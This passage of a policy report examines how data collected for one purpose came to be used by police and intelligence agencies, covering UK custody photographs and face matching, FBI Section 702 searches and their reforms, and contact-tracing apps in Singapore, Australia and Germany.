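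These figures are reassuring but inconclusive. Laboratories brought in a more sensitive method in 2014, which could have hidden a small loss. Some of the deleted people have presumably committed crimes since, and nobody can count the matches their profiles would have produced. The 4.6 percent from 2005 suggests there were some. Still, a person who commits a crime can be caught if later arrested for something else, since police may check the new profile against old traces before deleting it. The deletions have therefore probably left some crimes unsolved, but far fewer than the government's figures in Strasbourg implied.

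### Custody photographs

The 2012 Act covers DNA and fingerprints but not the custody photographs that police usually take when they arrest someone. The solicitor Iain Gould, in *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See* (2026), attributes the difference to the technology of the time. People recognised DNA and fingerprints as sensitive, but it did not seem possible for machines to search photographs on a large scale.

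A few weeks after the Act passed, the High Court ruled in a case brought by RMC and FJ, two people whom London's Metropolitan Police had arrested but who had not been convicted. It found the force's policy of keeping their photographs unlawful because the policy made too little distinction between the guilty and the innocent. The judges gave the police "months, not years" to write a new policy and did not order immediate deletion.

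The government responded almost five years later with the Home Office's *Custody Image Review* (2017). Unconvicted people could now ask police to delete their photographs, and police would normally have to agree. The Home Office decided against a general deletion because forces would have had to review all 19 million images by hand, as Biometric Update's *UK police told to remove images of innocent people from police database* reported. Deletion on request had removed few profiles from the DNA database. A parliamentary committee called the arrangement for photographs unacceptable in 2018 because many people did not know they could apply, according to Police Professional's *Lack of automatic custody image deletion ‘unacceptable’*.

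The manual review would have been so laborious because of how engineers had built the system. Local forces upload photographs to the Police National Database, a shared intelligence store, where each image is attached to a record of contact with the police but not linked to the outcome of the case. Officials therefore could not find and delete the unconvicted people's photographs in bulk, as LEDS Open Space's *Custody Image Part 1 Discussion Paper* (2020) explains. In 2019 a minister was still promising automatic deletion "when this was possible", according to LEDS Open Space's *Custody Image Part 3 Update Paper* (2019). The difficulty was real, but it also resulted from earlier choices, and the police bore little of the harm from leaving it unsolved.

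Police had added face-matching software to the same database in 2014. An investigator can submit a security camera still and receive a list of similar faces from custody photographs. Parliament had long allowed police to use these photographs to prevent and detect crime, so the police needed no new law. This is closer to function creep in Koops's sense than anything that happened to the DNA database. Officers once used a custody photograph to recognise a person they had already dealt with, but now that person is included in every search for an unknown suspect, and Parliament never voted on the change.

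Suppose that in 2015 police arrested a man with no earlier convictions on suspicion of shoplifting, then released him without charge. They would have had to delete his DNA profile and fingerprints, but his photograph could still appear in a face-matching search today. Police would probably have adopted face matching even if the DNA rules had not tightened, and there is no good evidence that the tighter rules led them to it. But Parliament's safeguards covered only certain types of material, so they did not apply to photographs when those became just as useful. A rule for AI testing that protected a model's scores but not the transcripts of its answers could fail in the same way.

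*UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (Biometric Update, 2025) reported that police ran more than 250,000 face searches in 2024 and that the police inspectorate wanted forces to search the databases before closing any investigation. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), and 74 percent returned at least one possible match, which is only a lead. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, disclosed in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025) that it had only just learned of bias in the search algorithm, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

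Police still hold custody photographs unlawfully. The biometrics commissioner for England and Wales warned that police could use millions of them in face searches, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*. In November 2026 the inspectorate again found custody images that forces should have deleted, and reported that some investigators did not know a face match was intelligence, not evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) also reported the inspectors' finding that no comprehensive statute governs facial recognition. The minister, Jones (2026), was asked in April 2026 about a legal duty to delete the photographs of people never charged or convicted, and pointed to the existing code of practice and police guidance in *Police Custody*.

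The government now plans to legislate. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a statutory code and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. It also promises, from 2027, a new search algorithm that the Home Office describes as free of bias. Better software would reduce false matches but would not settle whose photographs police may search, and the announcement does not mention deleting any. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the law itself and which it would leave to the code. As of 17 November, the government had not introduced the bill in Parliament.

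## How the FBI searched foreign-intelligence data for other purposes

Agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) used data from a surveillance programme aimed at foreigners abroad to look up American protesters, political donors and members of Congress. A US court let the FBI keep the data but pressed it to change how agents searched, whereas a British court ruling on a similar problem led the government to delete data. From 2021 the FBI changed its software and approval rules, and by 2025 the reported number of searches for Americans had fallen by more than 99 percent.

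### How Americans' messages get into the data

Congress enacted Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. The section lets the government collect the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes to be outside the United States, to obtain foreign intelligence on matters such as terrorism, spying and weapons proliferation. The government compels American communications companies to hand over the messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the categories of intelligence and the agencies' procedures, usually once a year, but the government needs no court order for each target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

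The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but it does collect their messages to and from foreigners who are targets, which officials call incidental collection. If a woman in Ohio emails a supplier in Istanbul who is a target, the government stores her messages along with his, even if nobody suspects her of anything. The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3 percent of the total in 2025, or roughly 10,600.

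A "US person query" searches data already collected for a term linked to an American, such as a name, phone number or email address. The legal term "US person" also covers permanent residents and many companies. An agent can use such a query to read private messages that the FBI would have needed a court order to intercept directly, so critics call it a backdoor search.

An agent must be searching for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design it to avoid retrieving other material. Until 2024 the FBI could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes, which the other three agencies with access to the raw data could not. Some police use of the data was therefore lawful from the start. In 2018 Congress required agents to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches that looked only for evidence of a crime.

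### Searches without an adequate reason

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is the fullest public account of what went wrong. It draws on the surveillance court's opinions. Justice Department lawyers who audit the FBI found few problems in the programme's first years, but a growing number of improper searches from about 2016. Some agents, for example, vetted lists of people by searching the data for derogatory information, without considering whether they had any reason to expect foreign intelligence about each person.

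In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as agents were applying them, violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. It cited "a large number of unjustified queries" about Americans. The violations continued, and in 2020 and 2021 the Justice Department reported searches for:

- people arrested during the civil unrest and protests of summer 2020;
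- people suspected of involvement in the breach of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021;
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign;
- members of Congress.

Some of these people may have been legitimate subjects of a criminal investigation, but the searches broke the rules because the agents had no specific facts suggesting that searching the Section 702 data for them would return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

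In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent" and the FBI's reading of the search standard "unreasonably lenient". It noted that the FBI had never applied for the court order that Congress had required since 2018, although the Justice Department had reported several violations of that requirement. The court said it "strains credulity" that the FBI ran no crime-only searches for Americans in one three-month period, as the department had reported. Disagreement between the FBI and its overseers about the rules contributed to the problems. According to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), an earlier inspector general's report found that FBI lawyers and Justice Department officials often differed over basic definitions, and that poor communication between them delayed reports to the court.

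Many agents did not know they were searching foreign-intelligence data, because the FBI's systems let them search several databases at once and included the Section 702 data unless they opted out. FBI staff had designed the systems this way so that nobody would miss a threat. A batch tool also let an agent search for many names under one justification, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

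In this history, the default setting best fits Koops's definition of function creep. Routine FBI checks covered intercepted messages whenever an agent left the setting unchanged, though nobody had openly decided that they should. The search for 19,000 donors was a more ordinary abuse because somebody had to load the list.

### Opt-ins, approvals and written reasons

In June and August 2021 the FBI changed the default in its two main search systems so that searches excluded Section 702 data unless agents chose to include it. The software could remind agents if they had left it out. The number of searches for Americans dropped sharply within months, and in April 2022 the court wrote that the new setting was the only apparent explanation. A limit on batch searches, introduced at about the same time, may explain a little of the drop, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General also found that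 the opt-in had eliminated most accidental searches.

The FBI first required one of its lawyers to approve any batch of 100 or more searches, and in September 2023 it extended that rule to batches of any size. Auditors had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batches between 2019 and 2021. After the extension they found two that failed the search standard. Agents also ran fewer batches, with 51 in the spring of 2022 and five in the spring of 2025.

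The FBI needed several attempts to make agents justify their searches in writing. In 2019 it began requiring them to give a reason before they could see the results of a search for an American, but it let them pick one from a drop-down list. The court doubted that a menu choice counted as a written statement of facts, and in autumn 2021 the FBI replaced the menu with a blank text field. Auditors then found that some agents had run searches and used workarounds to read the results without writing anything, so since September 2023 agents have had to enter the explanation before the software runs the search. The share of audited searches that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022 and to less than 1 percent in the year after April 2024.

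These percentages can't show how much each change achieved, because the FBI also introduced new training, guidance and penalties in the same period. The inspector general did not try to separate the effects. Still, serious violations continued through 2020 and into 2021 despite new guidance and training in 2019, and compliance improved after the software and the approval rules changed. Auditors could also check the written reasons for a search, whereas previously they had to ask agents to recall why they had run it weeks or months before.

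Since March 2022, searches for politicians, journalists and political organisations have needed approval from the FBI's deputy director. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had refused several requests, and another witness remembered two or three refusals. The FBI keeps no record of refusals. The inspector general recommended that it keep one, suggesting that a spreadsheet would do, but the FBI declined, saying this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. Eurodac's statistics also omit refused police requests. These omissions make it difficult for outsiders to judge how strict the approvers are in either system.

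### The 2024 law

Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act wrote the opt-in setting, batch approvals and written justifications into law, so the FBI could no longer drop them on its own. It also added requirements that a supervisor or lawyer approve every search for an American, except in emergencies, and that the Justice Department audit each search within 180 days. The new rules also barred political appointees from approving batches or politically sensitive searches.

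The act also banned searches whose only purpose was to find evidence of a crime. It made exceptions for threats to life and for legal discovery, which requires finding and preserving material for a court case, including evidence that might help a defendant. ODNI reports 1,081 discovery searches in the year to November 2025, up from 113 the year before, and none for threats to life. Agents looked at the results of 245 searches. The FBI reported that it opened no criminal investigations unrelated to national security against Americans based on Section 702 data in 2023, 2024 or 2025.

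The ban stops an agent from checking the data for evidence of a crime such as ordinary tax fraud, but it does not stop the FBI from investigating terrorism or foreign hacking, which are crimes as well as intelligence matters.

The same act also expanded the programme by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025, the court rejected the government's first application to collect data for this purpose because the procedures did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved a revised version in April. Only the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency may acquire this data for their own use. As with Eurodac, lawmakers added the new purpose openly while tightening the rules for the old ones.

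Congress did not require agents to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. A proposal to require one failed in the House of Representatives by a single vote, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by opponents of warrantless searches.

### How many searches the FBI reported

The intelligence community publishes an estimate of the FBI's searches for Americans each year. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

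| Year ending in November | Reported searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figure for 2021 is a misleading baseline because most of the increase over 2020 came from batches of searches in one investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. Measured from 2020, the fall to 2022 is still 86 percent, compared with 96 percent from 2021.

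The counting method has also changed. The FBI used to count every search, but starting with its 2022 figures it has counted each search term once, however many agents used it. The table uses the new method throughout. Just Security reports that the old method gave up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and around 200,000 for 2022. The fall is about as steep under either method, so the change in method did not cause it. But comparing the old figure for 2021 with a new figure for a later year would exaggerate the decline.

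Even the new figures count search terms rather than people, and one person may account for ten terms, including a name, a passport number and several email addresses. If a batch of 50 terms includes one American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans, which raises the total. But agents also mislabel searches, which lowers it. In 2021 auditors found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, over 90 percent of which were searches for Americans marked as something else.

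The 2024 act took effect almost five months into the FBI's reporting year, so the fall to 5,518 searches is not a clean before-and-after comparison. Reported searches rose by about a third in 2025, which ODNI calls a slight increase. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, reports an overall drop of 94 percent from 2022 to 2025.

### A search tool that escaped the count

The inspector general found good compliance in the first year of the 2024 act. Justice Department auditors reviewed 9,089 searches, including repeats, that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the search standard, more than half because of typing errors and only 18 because the agent lacked sufficient facts. Another 49 met the standard but lacked a lawyer's approval. The inspector general relied on the auditors' judgements and did not recheck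 individual searches.

However, the auditors could review only the searches that the software had recorded. In August 2024 they learned that a filter in the FBI's main system let agents choose from a list of everyone who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read those people's messages. Picking an American from the list was a search for an American, but the software did not treat it as one. It required no approval or written reason and kept no record.

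Justice Department lawyers took several months to conclude that using the filter counted as a search. The FBI switched it off in early 2025, rebuilt it to record each use, and later switched it back on. Nobody can reconstruct how often agents used the old version or whose messages they read. The lawyers thought most uses would probably have met the search standard, because the filter only narrowed a search an agent had already run, and the narrower search would usually be proper if the original was.

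Just Security argues that the true number of searches for 2024 and 2025 is therefore unknown, as is the compliance rate. This is right, and the 98.6 percent compliance rate among audited searches can't be taken as the rate for all searches. The effect on the trend is less clear, because the filter may have existed for years, in which case the earlier totals are also too low. Unrecorded filtering seems unlikely to account for a drop of hundreds of thousands of searches, but the missing records make this impossible to check.

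The auditors have no direct access to the FBI's main system, but they sometimes watch agents use it during visits to field offices. On these visits they have found features that break the rules without leaving a trace in the logs. An auditor of an AI testing body could also miss unauthorised uses by examining only the access records that the body's own software produces.

The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in April 2025 the FBI eliminated its senior leadership post and moved the office into another division. The inspector general could not yet say whether these changes would make the office less effective.

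### The renewal fight of 2026

Section 702 has always had a sunset clause. Congress renewed the section without substantive change in 2012, but added limits on searches in 2018 and again in 2024, when supporters needed votes for renewal. The next renewal deadline was 20 April 2026.

This time Congress could not agree on a long-term renewal. In mid-April the House rejected a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one that President Trump had demanded, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported, and Congress extended the authority only to 30 April. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill would have widened criminal penalties for abuse and required written statements from the FBI for searches involving Americans' information, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate declined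 to take it up, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Both chambers then passed another short extension, to 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

In June, seven Senate Republicans voted to block debate on a bipartisan deal (Bullis, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*, 2026). The House prepared a last-minute extension, but by then a dispute over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting director of national intelligence threatened the vote (CBS News, *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power*). Members of both parties helped defeat the attempts at a temporary extension (Associated Press, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and the surveillance authority lapsed on 12 June. More than a month later, lawmakers seemed in no hurry to restore it (Roll Call,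 *Where has all the FISA fire gone?*, 2026).

CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* noted that the practical effect of a lapse is disputed. The court's approvals last up to a year, and in earlier renewal fights the government argued that it could keep collecting under an existing approval after the statute expired. A sunset clause also does not by itself delete messages agencies have already stored.

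One safeguard, the requirement to audit every search for an American, was due to end by 20 April 2026 whether or not Congress renewed the programme. The inspector general had urged the Justice Department to continue the audits anyway, and the FBI said it would keep working with the department to review every such search.

### The "wall" and the case against strict separation

Many American officials distrust strict limits on the use of intelligence because of what happened before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 1978 surveillance act made wiretaps easier to obtain for foreign intelligence than for criminal cases. To stop prosecutors from exploiting this, judges and Justice Department lawyers came to insist that foreign intelligence be the primary purpose of such surveillance. In 1995 the attorney general issued procedures for contacts between the FBI's intelligence agents and criminal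 prosecutors. People called the resulting barrier "the wall".

The 9/11 Commission concluded in its 2004 report that officials had misunderstood and misapplied these procedures almost from the beginning. Agents shared much less than the rules allowed. In late August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom it connected with the bombing of the warship USS Cole, had entered the United States. A criminal investigator on the Cole case asked to join the search for him. Colleagues told the investigator the wall forbade it, and he wrote back that "someday someone will die". The FBI gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Two weeks later al-Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon.

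The Commission believed that detaining al-Mihdhar and a fellow hijacker might have derailed the plot, and it recommended that agencies share information far more readily. Congress had already made sharing easier in October 2001 by requiring only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of a wiretap under the 1978 act.

Opponents of strict limits conclude from this that agents will avoid even permitted searches, because they risk punishment for breaking a use restriction but usually face no consequences for failing to run a useful search. The rule then blocks work that it was never meant to block. The FBI shows signs of this today. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that they were very concerned about the fall in searches and feared that agents might miss serious threats. Some had heard colleagues call the penalties for improper searches "FISA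 jail". Nobody can know in advance which stored message will matter, so the harm from skipping a search stays hidden until an attack happens.

The Commission's findings answer much of this objection. It found that the investigator could lawfully have joined the search and that the National Security Agency had cleared its information for him to use, but everyone involved was confused about the rules. This suggests a need for clearer rules and someone with the authority to answer questions quickly. The objection still has some force, because complicated rules predictably confuse people. If a government AI tester could use its results only for research, its staff would need to know beforehand whether they could warn the police about a planned attack they came across.

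In 2001 the wall stopped an investigator with relevant expertise from pursuing a named suspect in a terrorist bombing. The current rules would let an agent search for such a person, and they waive prior approval when lives are at risk. The searches that the surveillance court condemned were quite different: in one, the FBI searched for 19,000 campaign donors without suspecting most of them of anything. An agency can forbid searches like that and still let agents search for a named suspect.

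Just Security goes further and argues that a warrant requirement would make agents less overcautious. If a judge decided on each search, an agent with a weak case would risk only a refusal, and the FBI could drop some of its internal checks. The decline in searches also weakens the government's old argument that warrants would overwhelm the courts. Court rulings have given the proposal some support. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching the data for an American is a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting it, and a lower court later ruled that searches in the same case had been unconstitutional. But applying for a warrant also takes time, and some agents might not bother to apply.

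Neither side can say how many useful searches the limits have prevented. The FBI, the Justice Department's auditors and the inspector general have not analysed why the number of searches fell. The people who told the inspector general about reluctant agents were describing colleagues, and none of the witnesses who run searches said they were reluctant themselves. Some of the searches that no longer happen were accidental, but others may have been worth running. An agency that imposed similar limits could learn more by recording the requests that staff abandon or supervisors refuse.

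## Contact-tracing apps and the police

Governments that built contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic could still choose what data to hold, whereas the FBI already held the messages its agents searched, so courts and Congress could only argue about how agents used them. Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person has been near, so that they can get tested or stay at home. An app can speed this up, but a list of who was near whom would also be useful in police investigations. In Singapore, police could demand the data despite a public promise to the contrary. In Germany, they obtained it despite a legal ban, while in Australia a stricter ban seems to have worked. Apple and Google designed a system that produced no central list of contacts.

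| System | What it recorded | Who could put names to the records |
|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether (Singapore) | Other users who had been close by | The health ministry, once it had a user's log |
| COVIDSafe (Australia) | Other users who had been close by | State and territory health authorities, after an upload the user agreed to |
| Luca (Germany) | Visits to restaurants, bars and events | The local health office, if the venue also released the data |
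| Apple and Google's system | Random codes from nearby phones | No central body |

### Singapore's promise

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020. It used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. The phone encrypted this log and deleted entries after 25 days. If the owner tested positive, the log went to the health ministry. Users registered with a mobile number and later also a national identity number, so officials could quickly identify contacts. In June, Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, assured Parliament that the data was "only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020).

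Sign-up was voluntary at first, and it was slow. According to the opposition leader Singh (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, it reached the government's target of 70 percent only on 21 December 2020, after officials had begun handing out wearable tokens that did the same job as the app.

Two weeks later a member of Parliament asked whether police could use the data. Tan (2021), a junior home affairs minister, replied in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets them obtain any data for a criminal investigation. At 12.25 that afternoon the app's privacy statement had still stated that the health ministry would use the data solely for contact tracing. *TraceTogether and police investigations*, by the opposition member Giam (2021), includes screenshots showing that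 the wording changed later that day. The next day Balakrishnan (2021) told Parliament in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

If that is true, nobody decided to turn TraceTogether into a police tool. The police power was older than the app and covered everything Parliament had not exempted. Tan had listed among the safeguards a penalty of up to two years in prison for officials who disclosed the data without authorisation or misused it. But a police request under the code was authorised, so the penalty did not protect users against police use of their data.

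According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Clarification by Minister for Foreign Affairs (TraceTogether)* (2021), the home affairs minister said that police would largely restrict themselves to very serious offences, but acknowledged that this was a matter of discretion and "not in the legislation". Three days later, in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government admitted its "error" in not mentioning the code and promised a law.

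The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), passed in February, lets police use contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious offence, including killings, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. This restriction overrides other laws and covers data the apps had already collected. An official or contractor who uses the data for anything else risks two years in prison, a fine of S$20,000 or both. Anyone who receives an unlawful order for the data may refuse it. Ministers cannot add offences to the list without going back to Parliament.

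Some members wanted a longer list that included molestation and crimes against vulnerable people. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, agreed that the data would help to solve such crimes but ranked them below the seven categories. He also conceded that if one trial covers both a serious and a minor offence, it is not feasible to keep the data out of the minor charge.

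Ministers argued that no data should be out of reach when lives are at stake, and Tan asked members to imagine police hunting for the rest of a terrorist cell. Giam, who supported the bill reluctantly, asked whether solving one crime would be worth one outbreak that tracers missed because people had switched the app off. Neither side had much evidence. By Tan's count, police had requested TraceTogether data once, for a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. That count did not cover SafeEntry, the companion system for checking in at venues. Participation was 78 percent the day after the disclosure and about 80 percent a month later, so it did not visibly collapse, but people who had signed up could still pause the app or stop carrying the token.

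The law let a minister decide when Singapore no longer needed the apps, and Giam feared that the day might never come, but it did in January 2024. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), an announcement on the digital ministry's website, officials then deleted all the tracing data except the material from the 2020 murder, which police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. The request for that material had produced nothing useful.

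### Australia's ban

Australia released COVIDSafe on 26 April 2020, according to the parliamentary briefing *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Bill 2020* (Parliament of Australia, 2020). The app worked much like TraceTogether. A phone logged its Bluetooth contacts, and if the owner tested positive and consented, the log went to a national data store that state and territory contact tracers could consult.

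Within three weeks Parliament had made misuse of the app's data a crime. The Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* (2020) banned collecting, using or disclosing the data except for contact tracing and a few supporting tasks, such as keeping the system secure. Police could use the data only to investigate and prosecute breaches of these rules. Offenders faced up to five years in prison, a fine or both, and the attorney-general put the fine at A$63,000 in a statement reproduced by the Law Society of NSW (2020). The same penalties applied to anyone who decrypted the data on a phone or forced another person to use the app.

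The Act also dealt with the problem that Singapore's ministers said they had overlooked. One section overrode any other Australian law that would have permitted a forbidden use, so police could not rely on their general powers. Like the lawmakers behind Eurodac, Australia's Parliament could not stop its successors from changing how the data could be used, but it required any later Act lifting the ban to say so expressly. Another section prevented intelligence agencies and a range of enforcement bodies from running the data store.

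Intelligence agencies nevertheless collected some of the data. The Act allowed this if it was incidental to lawfully collecting something else. iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months* gives executing a warrant as an example, since an agency that copies everything on a suspect's phone also copies the app's log. The agency then had to delete the log as soon as practicable and could not otherwise access it. According to the privacy commissioner's *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2020* (Falk, 2020), the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees six agencies, found no evidence that any of them had decrypted, accessed or used the data. The inspector-general reached the same conclusion in the last review, two years later.

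This is fairly good evidence about the intelligence agencies, because the inspector-general had reviewed their procedures and been briefed on their technical capabilities. It is not evidence about the police, because the inspector-general does not oversee them. Falk's office received no complaints about the app in its first six months, but people whose logs police had secretly read would not have known to complain.

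The ban was also never tested much. *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022* (Falk, 2022) records that when Falk's staff inspected the eight state and territory health authorities, only three had ever accessed the data store. Since contact tracers rarely used the store, it probably held little that police would want. Falk's first and last reports record no investigations, so it is hard to know how much the threat of prison deterred anyone. A milder approach did work with a real estate agent and a sporting body, which stopped practices that appeared to break the rules after Falk's office contacted them. The health minister declared the app unnecessary in August 2022, and Falk's staff confirmed that the health department had deleted everything in the data store.

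### How police in Mainz got a guest list

Germany's Luca app recorded visits to venues rather than encounters between people. Guests entered their contact details, scanned a code when they arrived at a restaurant or event, and checked out when they left. The app encrypted these records so that the venue and the health office both had to take part in unlocking them, according to *Anlage A Beschreibung des luca Systems*, a system description published by the German district of Hochsauerlandkreis. In a reply published by the freedom-of-information site FragDenStaat (2021), one health office said the encryption had kept it from tracing guests in one case because a restaurant had lost its private key.

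The law was strict too. Under Germany's Infection Protection Act, officials could use contact data collected for infection control only to trace contacts.

On 29 November 2021 a man suffered severe head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz, and he died some days later. Police and prosecutors wanted witnesses, so they asked the local health office for the guests' details. The office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant to get them (Murphy, 2022, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). The app's operator then gave the office data on 21 people, and police contacted and questioned them.

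The authorities later admitted that this was unlawful. The state's data protection commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann, opened proceedings and said that the prosecutors and the health office had either not known the law or disregarded it, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). Either explanation is a problem for anyone relying on a legal ban. Training might help officials who do not know the law, but those who disregard it need a reason to fear getting caught.

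The encryption failed for a related reason. Its designers had to let a health office unlock guest lists after an infection, and the software could not verify that the infection was real. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reported that the operator, culture4life, said it often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them. In Mainz, the police went through the health office, whose requests the company was supposed to grant.

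DW knew of no other case in which police had obtained Luca data, though police elsewhere had tried. A Berlin legislator cited requests to health offices in Baden-Württemberg in a question answered in the Senatsverwaltung für Inneres, Digitalisierung und Sport's *Datenabfragen durch Sicherheitsbehörden bei Luca-App-Betreibern und Gesundheitsämtern* (2022). Police also came across contact details on paper. According to a report to the state parliament, the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, police in Mainz's state identified a suspect from a contact slip he had filled in, and prosecutors dropped the case in March 2022 because they considered the information unusable. The ban therefore had an effect, though a late one. But according to the same report, the chief prosecutor in Koblenz considered police access to contact data permissible in three other cases because the crimes were serious. The law had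 changed during the pandemic, so whether access was lawful may depend on when each case arose.

### Random codes that stay on the phone

Apple and Google make the operating systems that run nearly all smartphones. In April 2020 they published a design that health authorities could build their own apps on. It warns people that they may have been exposed without telling anyone else whom they met. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) describes how it works:

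1. Each day the phone generates a random 16-byte number, the daily key. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so two phones will almost never pick the same one. The phone keeps the last 14.
2. The phone derives a second key from the daily key and uses it to encrypt the number of the current ten-minute interval. The result is a 16-byte code that looks random. Anyone with the daily key can calculate all 144 possible codes for that day, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from a code to the key.
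3. The phone broadcasts the code over Bluetooth and switches to a new one about every 15 minutes. Nearby phones store the codes they receive.
4. If the owner tests positive and agrees to share, the phone uploads up to 14 daily keys to a server. The keys of people who never test positive stay on their phones.
5. Every participating phone downloads the uploaded keys, recalculates their codes and looks for them among the codes it has stored. For one patient with 14 keys, that means checking 14 × 144 = 2,016 codes. If the phone finds a match, it can warn its owner.

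Suppose someone kills a man in a bar and a detective gets a court order for the app's server. The server holds random numbers from people who tested positive, with no names, places or contacts. The victim's phone would contain codes from people who were near him that evening, but the detective couldn't identify those people without the daily keys stored on their own phones. A detective who had already seized a suspect's phone could in principle extract its keys and check whether the victim's phone had recorded the matching codes. The design therefore prevents a search for unknown suspects but might not stop police from checking whether a known suspect was near the victim.

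TraceTogether stored its logs on the phone, as Apple and Google's system does. The important difference was that Singapore's health ministry could turn a log into a list of people, which no central body can do in Apple and Google's system.

Health authorities lost that list as well. Balakrishnan had told Parliament in 2020 that TraceTogether sometimes gave tracers a preliminary list of close contacts automatically, so that they could isolate people sooner. An app built on Apple and Google's system could only warn its users, and authorities had to rely on them to act. There is little direct testimony about the loss. The Dutch health ministry (Ministerie van VWS) wrote in a design paper for its app that the choice of protocol partly dictated its approach and that it needed "suboptimal workarounds". It planned to keep reviewing whether the choice was still right.

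Singapore kept its own design, but Apple's software suspended Bluetooth scanning when TraceTogether was running in the background, and repeated talks with the company produced no satisfactory solution. This was one reason the government developed the tokens, which accounted for most of the programme's cost of about S$180 million, according to the Ministry of Health's *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing, Total Programme Cost* (2026). When a member of Parliament asked how many cases the app had found, the ministry replied that it had deleted the detailed records, so it is now impossible to establish whether the list of contacts was worth the money.

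### Is design stronger than law?

These cases seem to suggest that technical design protects data better than law does. Singapore's police could override a promise, and officials in Mainz broke a clear ban, but nobody can obtain a list that does not exist, whether by court order or by breaking the rules.

Luca is the main counterexample, because police got its data despite a careful technical design and a ban. When an official has the key, encryption works much like a rule about when the official may use it. The relevant question is therefore whether anybody can read the data, and in most systems somebody needs to. Luca's encryption still forced police to involve the health office when they could not get the data from the company. Police then had to contact 21 witnesses, which made the source of the information harder to hide.

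Apple and Google's system also depends on rules. When a phone uploads its keys, the server could record details of the upload that help identify the phone's owner. The specification forbids the server's operator from retaining these details but does not make it technically impossible.

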